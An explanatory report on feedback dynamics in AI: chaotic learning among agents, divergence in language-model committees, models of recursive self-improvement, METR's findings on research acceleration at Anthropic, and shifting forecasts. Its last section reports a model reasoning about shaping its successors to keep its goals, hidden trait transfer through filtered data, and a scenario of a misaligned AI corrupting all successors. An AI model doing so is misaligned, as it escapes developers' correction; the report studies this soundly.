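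In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the AI and its users have the same goal, the users adapt to the AI, and their prompts only partly reveal what they want. In every version of the problem, the system has some chance of settling at an inferior outcome because it has explored too little. In some versions, it ends up worse than it started. *NOVA* (2026) finds that, in a related model, continually mixing in a fixed base distribution remedies the problem by preventing any option from disappearing permanently.

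### Learners that overshoot together

Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, consider several learners that predict the same outcome and change it by acting on their predictions. Their example is hedge funds whose trades move the prices they forecast. In the simplest case, each learner divides its weight between two pieces of information, putting x on one and 1 − x on the other. If all the learners start with the same x and use the same learning rate η, a single number describes the whole group, and each round changes it as follows:

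new x = x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(u(x − v)))

Here v is the balance point. When x is above v, it falls in the next round, and when it is below v, it rises. The strength of this correction, u, is proportional to η × (1 + L), where L is the learners' combined influence on the outcome.

Near the balance point, each round multiplies the distance from v by 1 − u × v × (1 − v). In Piliouras and Yu's simulated example, v is 0.7 and u is 20 × η × (1 + L). With η = 0.05 and L = 4, u is 5 and the multiplier is −0.05, so x settles almost at once. With L = 14, u is 15 and the multiplier is −2.15, so each correction overshoots and leaves x more than twice as far from v on the other side. Starting from 0.2, x goes to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985, 0.472 and 0.965. The process stretches differences and then folds them back, because x must stay between 0 and 1.

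In this loop, unlike most others in the report, acting on a prediction makes it wrong, as when drivers crowd onto a road that was forecast to be clear. The error changes direction each round and grows only because the correction is too strong, much as gradient descent overshoots when the learning rate is too high.

Piliouras and Yu prove that the group becomes Li-Yorke chaotic once L is large enough. In this kind of chaos, there is an uncountable set of starting points, more than even an endless list could hold. Any two trajectories that start in this set repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other and then move apart by more than some fixed distance. The proof uses Li and Yorke's 1975 theorem that a continuous rule mapping an interval into itself is chaotic in this sense if it has a cycle that repeats after exactly three steps.

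A smaller fixed learning rate raises the threshold but does not remove it. With η = 0.005 instead of 0.05, a combined influence of 149 gives the same u as 14 did before, so the sequence is the same. The influence can come from many small learners or a single powerful one. Piliouras and Yu also prove, under some technical conditions, that for any level of influence a small enough learning rate makes the learners converge. A group can therefore avoid chaos if its members lower their learning rates as others join, but each member needs to know the group's combined influence.

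Adjusting the learning rate automatically does not always prevent chaos. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) studies a large population of drivers who choose between two routes that get slower as more people use them. The share of drivers on one route follows the same formula as x. The drivers change their choices faster when the two routes have performed about equally well on average, and more slowly when one has been clearly better. The system is still Li-Yorke chaotic if the slowest rate is high enough and the balance point is not exactly one half. Earlier work had proved convergence in such games for learning rates that keep decreasing, but here the rates never fall towards zero.

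A typical run can be predictable even in a system with Li-Yorke chaos. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues stress that the chaotic set need not attract other trajectories. In one of their examples, a chaotic attractor exists alongside a repeating cycle, and the starting point determines which one a run approaches. A run that starts at 0.2 ends up in the chaotic attractor with adaptive learning rates and in the cycle with a fixed rate. In another example, the motion looks chaotic for a long time and then becomes regular.

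### Players who learn from each other

Two learners are enough to produce chaos. In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) have two reinforcement learners play rock-scissors-paper. Each learner favours moves that have earned more, with older rewards gradually losing weight. Sato and Crutchfield vary the second player's reward for a tie. At a reward of 0.025, the two players' strategies settle into a repeating cycle, and at −0.365 they follow a chaotic attractor. The largest Lyapunov exponent is positive, indicating chaos, over a substantial part of the range they tested.

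Rock-scissors-paper might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. Each player keeps a score Q for every move. After each round, the score becomes

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The memory loss α sets how quickly old results fade. At α = 0.01, a result counts half as much after 69 rounds. The intensity β sets how strongly the player favours moves with high scores.

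Galla and Farmer found that learning was usually stable when memories were short and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss, and usually unstable when memories were long and the players' payoffs were unrelated. In the unstable region, the strategies followed cycles or chaotic attractors, some of which varied in so many independent directions that the motion looked random. A player could favour a move for a while and later play it with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

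Readers can use the map to predict the type of behaviour even where the exact behaviour is unpredictable. If they know how long the players' memories are and how closely the payoffs are related, they can estimate whether the players will settle. The estimate is least reliable near the boundary, where games with the same settings can behave differently.

The stable region shrinks as more players join. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculate its boundary for games with a very large number of moves. If the payoffs are unrelated, p players settle at a unique outcome only when

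α / β > √(e × (p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. The ratio must be above 1.65 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. For players with opposed interests, no fixed value of the ratio remains stable as the number of players grows without limit. Sanders and colleagues could check the formula only in small simulations, with at most five players, and in the five-player games each had only four moves. The boundary there was in roughly the predicted position but not exactly on it.

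Players with shared interests and long memories reach one of several stable outcomes, depending on where they started. This is path dependence rather than chaos, so forecasts improve as the players approach one of the outcomes.

Chaos can also arise without carefully chosen payoffs. Cheung and Tao (2020), in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*, prove that a common learning rule makes small differences in the players' accumulated payoffs grow exponentially in a family of two-player games, and that a randomly drawn game has a real chance of belonging to this family. Two computers that round numbers differently can therefore calculate very different histories for the same game.

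None of these theorems directly covers large language models. They describe learners with a few options, a simple update rule and, in many cases, a learning rate that never falls to zero. Galla and Farmer's rule approximates fairly well how people learn in laboratory games, but their payoffs are random numbers, whereas real tasks have structure that may steer learners towards the same answer. Developers also usually lower the learning rate during training and mix in data that the models did not influence, and both tend to stabilise a feedback loop. The results apply best to systems that continually adapt to one another with little outside data, such as competing trading programs.

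### Committees of language models

Groups of language models can also diverge while their weights stay fixed. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026), committees of five agents discuss a policy question for 20 rounds. In every round, each agent writes an argument and states how strongly it favours each of three options. The researchers average these preferences across the committee and track how far the averages of different runs move apart.

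In one set of experiments, a model with 7 billion weights ran on a single graphics processor with every source of chance removed, so that repeated runs were identical. Committees of agents then discussed 20 versions of each of 12 questions, which differed only in wording or layout. On nearly all the questions, committees given different versions moved further apart as the discussion went on, and the change of wording often altered the final recommendation. When the agents judged the question once, independently, their decision was often less sensitive to wording, though not always. Discussion therefore seems to amplify differences that the wording has already caused.

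In other experiments, the researchers used commercial models and repeated exactly the same question at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. The runs still diverged. The table gives the growth rate for a health policy question, and the factor by which that rate multiplies a difference between rounds 3 and 20:

| Committee | Growth rate per round | Growth over 17 rounds |
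|---|---|---|
| Same model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Same model, different roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, different roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Giving the agents roles or mixing different models made differences grow faster, but doing both increased the growth rate less than mixing models alone. Even at the fastest rate, a difference doubles only about every seven rounds, whereas the rule 4x(1 − x) doubles it at every step. Shimao and colleagues do not claim to have proved chaos. A positive rate over 17 rounds is weak evidence of exponential growth, since a difference that increased by the same amount each round would also give a positive rate.

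Some of this divergence would occur without a committee. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one model on the same programming task at temperature 0. The runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then differed in one token and ended with opposite results. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) provides stronger evidence of chaos. It reports positive Lyapunov exponents over much of the range tested in three model families, and rounding errors were enough to make runs irreproducible. However, some runs that had looked chaotic fell into a repeating cycle after as many as 97,500 steps.

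Shimao and colleagues slowed the divergence by shortening the committee's memory. When each agent saw only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the growth rate fell in all four questions they tested. Galla and Farmer's simulated players also settled more readily when they forgot faster, although they learned by a very different rule.

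## Whether AI research done by AI amplifies small leads and errors

If a better AI model speeds up work on its successor, one company's small lead may grow with each new model. A forecaster's small error about how capable today's models are may grow in the same way. Either could also shrink, because research tends to get harder for whoever is further ahead.

### A reproduction number for AI research

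Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, weighs these two effects against each other. Capability, x, is the fall in the natural logarithm of the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. If one company's x is 0.05 higher than another's, it can do the same tasks for about 5 per cent less. A widening gap in x means that the lead is growing in percentage terms.

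The model has three main quantities. The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research. Only a fraction of that, χ, survives the development pipeline, because a good idea from an AI helps the next model only if somebody tests it and builds it in. The third quantity, σ, is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. Together they give the reproduction number:

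R = χa / σ

For example, if a = 6, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, a gain of 0.01 in capability raises research productivity by about 3 per cent through the loop, while the harder problems that follow lower it by about 2 per cent, so R is 1.5.

Now imagine two companies on the same path, one slightly ahead. Both advance at speed v, and an improvement takes one development cycle, τ, to return as faster research. Rearranged, Burtsev's equation for a small difference is

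change in gap per year = v × σ × (R × gap one cycle ago − gap now)

The gap therefore always moves towards R times its size one cycle earlier, so it grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Extra money, staff or hardware may raise v, but v multiplies both terms in the bracket, so in this simple model it changes only how fast the gap grows or fades.

The equation also limits how fast the gap can grow. In each cycle, the gap can approach but not exceed R times its earlier size, which is a continuous growth rate of at most ln R / τ. With R = 1.5 and a half-year cycle, a gap of 0.05 grows over two years to at most 0.05 × 1.5⁴, or about 0.25, at which point the leader does the same tasks for 22 per cent less. The maximum growth rate rises only with a shorter cycle or a higher R, not with faster research within each cycle.

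Actual growth may be far below the limit. In Burtsev's reference case, capability initially rises by 1/24 of a unit per year and σ is 2. With R at 1.5 and the same half-year cycle, the gap grows from 0.05 to only about 0.054 in two years.

This is simple growth, not chaos, because nothing in the equation brings separated paths back near each other. A forecaster who knew R, the cycle length and the speed of research could calculate how fast an error would grow.

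### When even the direction is unclear

When R passes 1, the growth rate of gaps passes smoothly through zero, so a gap that was shrinking very slowly begins to grow very slowly. At R = 1.02 and a half-year cycle, a gap takes at least 17 years to double. Burtsev concludes that an observer may be unable to tell a loop that has just become self-amplifying from ordinary fast progress.

A forecaster who knows only that R is between 0.7 and 1.3 cannot say whether a company that is slightly behind will catch up or fall further back. In the fastest case at each end of that range, a gap of 0.05 could shrink to 0.012 or grow to 0.14 in two years. Measuring today's capabilities more accurately would not help, because the uncertainty is about the feedback loop.

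R can also change as capability rises. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a frontier, at x = 1, and that σ = 2 / (1 − x). Research is then twice as hard to advance halfway to the frontier as at the start, in the sense that σ has doubled, and five times as hard at x = 0.8. For illustration, Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The scenarios below differ only in the recursive gain:

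| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the middle scenario, R starts at 0.75, passes 1 about a tenth of the way to the frontier, and drops below 1 again about three tenths of the way there. The self-amplifying phase ends well before AGI, but the capability gained during it remains. A new architecture could move the frontier outwards and start another self-amplifying phase.

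Burtsev does not offer these dates as forecasts. Nobody has measured *a*, and the 24 years come from surveys in which experts put AGI at around 2050. The scenarios do show that the strength of the loop affects the time from AGI to superintelligence far more than the time to AGI. Between the weakest and strongest loops in the table, the former shrinks more than a hundredfold and the latter about fivefold. A forecaster who is roughly right about when AGI arrives could therefore still badly misjudge what follows.

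### Leads between companies

The example so far assumes that the two companies learn nothing from each other. In practice, researchers change jobs, publish papers and use rival companies' AI models. Burtsev extends the mathematical model to several organisations and proves that they can be self-amplifying as a group even when R is below 1 inside each one.

Improvements that spread between companies can speed up the whole field while erasing the leader's advantage. Suppose two equal companies each have an internal gain of 0.7, and each improvement at one also returns at the other with a gain of 0.4. If both take a step forward, the step returns 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large, so their joint progress amplifies. If only one is ahead, its improvements also help the follower, so the lead returns 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 times as large and disappears over repeated rounds.

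A lead grows when companies have strong internal feedback loops and share little. With an internal gain of 1.1 and a transfer of 0.05, joint progress grows by a factor of 1.15 per cycle and the lead by a factor of 1.05. Predicting the field's pace is therefore a different task from predicting who will lead. In Burtsev's simulations, an open network took 2.8 years to go from AGI to superintelligence and a group of closed laboratories took 6.1, although the open network had 20 per cent less baseline research effort.

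### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold from economics and try to put numbers on it. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to speed up progress even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. In their main calculation, this happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

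- how much algorithms improve for each unit of growth in research effort
- how much research effort grows for each unit of AI capability
- how much capability grows when algorithms improve

They put the first quantity at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the third quantity at about 6.5. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives the threshold for the second, so the acceleration sustains itself if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

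For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold increase spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger.

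The data behind this conclusion are poor. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in May that an Anthropic staff survey on model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold.

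The threshold itself is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole development process. If research effort still triples, that estimate lowers the threshold in their formula to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already self-sustaining. An estimate of 2.5-fold growth for the first stage of training raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. Reasonable choices among published numbers therefore put the loop on either side of 1, so a forecaster cannot tell whether a gap will grow.

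Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then fails. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Spurts may come first where results are easy to check, such as in making software run faster, so AI could advance rapidly on research benchmarks without improving as much at other work.

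### Growth without a vertical asymptote

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asks how extreme such growth could become. Some economic models of AI research have a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability would become infinite. Nobody expects infinite capability, but the models imply explosive growth before that date. These models treat the feedback as continuous, whereas Ord counts separate cycles and calls the length of each one the generation time.

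If every trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. An asymptote requires trip times to fall towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period.

In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers instead reach 32 times their starting speed after four years, and their speed then doubles every three months. Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely, since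 training a model or building a chip factory takes time. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, and dangerously fast.

According to Ord, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth. For example, a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at a rate of xᵖ per year grows exponentially if p is 1, reaching 7.4 after two years. If p is 1.05, it reaches 8.2 after two years and becomes infinite after 20 years. Tests of AI capability are noisy enough to miss such a difference. Ord still counts a measured response above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and recommends tracking generation times as well.

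Whether AI progress seems to be speeding up can also depend on the scale a forecaster uses. Progress in computer chess, for example, has been roughly linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

Staff from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models and data on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

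METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

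When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR's possible explanations are that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the basis for these judgements. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

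The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit well with a single jump at the release of Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued only against a jump with no change of rate. The recent trend in METR's chart is about 29 points a year, and 1.63 times the old rate would be about 25. The two readings give similar forecasts for next year's models but suggest different causes, since a larger model can explain a jump without any feedback from AI research.

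Doubling the pace of progress does not by itself make R greater than 1. In Burtsev's scenario with a recursive gain of 0.5, R never exceeds 0.18, yet feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. To estimate R, researchers would have to find out whether each gain in capability adds more to research than the last. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is consistent with a strong loop, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

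Even a threshold written down in advance proved hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In early November the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

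### How far the forecasts have moved

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research changed greatly during 2026. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. They later revised the figure to about 75 per cent.

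The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

The largest change came less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's assessment to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The speed-up also put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

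They now focus on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest of the group and gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods produced these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

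| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only simulated histories that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of staff's own estimates of their productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

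The dates span more than a year and are not independent, since several methods depend on data from Anthropic. They are also sensitive to small additions. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulated histories to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the model's date moved later, because many of the previously accepted histories were accelerating too fast.

One surprise at 4 per cent does not prove the August model wrong, but it is ten-to-one evidence in favour of a model that had given the same event a 40 per cent chance. Other well-informed people were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was less surprised because he had already revised his expectations heavily towards faster progress. Anthropic had itself published an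 estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before the assessment.

Expectations had been lower still in a METR pilot study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8 per cent. Effective computing power combines hardware with better algorithms, so this measure differs from METR's later estimate.

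The date of a milestone also depends on decisions that these extrapolations leave out, and a forecast could turn out wrong because it persuaded people to slow down. Lifland and colleagues make their forecast conditional on no deliberate slowdown, but they also call for a pause. Cunningham and colleagues mention local opposition to data centres and new regulation as barriers.

### What a successor inherits

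All these forecasts are about when a system will reach some level of ability. The growth models have no variable for its values or habits, so a forecaster could get the date right and still face Conitzer's problem that nobody can say which kind of AI the process would produce.

A habit has its own loop gain, separate from R. Suppose the difference in a habit between two companies' models grows by 10 per cent per generation. With two generations a year it grows by 21 per cent a year, and with twelve it triples. If the difference instead shrinks by 10 per cent per generation, 28 per cent of it remains after twelve generations. Faster research therefore brings the outcome sooner, whether the difference is growing or shrinking, and leaves people less time to notice and correct the habit.

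*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models can pass on habits in ways people would not spot. The researchers gave a model a preference, for example for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a second model on what remained. The second model also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect failed when the two models were built on different base models. The paper proves that if both start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output moves the second towards the first, whatever the output is about.

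A developer who trains a new generation on text from the previous one therefore cannot rely on filtering out visible traces of a habit. But a successor with a new design and fresh random weights does not meet the condition for the effect. The experiments test only whether a trait passes from one model to the next, not whether it grows or fades over many generations. In Guo and colleagues' chains, where every generation started from the same original model, differences in grammar faded, but nobody has shown that goals behave the same way.

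A model might also influence its successors on purpose. In October 2026, the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would shape later models. It seemed to be trying to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This reasoning is evidence that a model can consider such a strategy, but not that later models would inherit the goals.

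In an extreme case Ord mentions, a single misaligned AI deliberately corrupts all its successors. If it succeeded, its goals would be locked in, and an accident in training one model could determine the values of every later one. R could be the same whether or not this happened, so even a perfect measurement of how fast AI was improving would give no warning of it.
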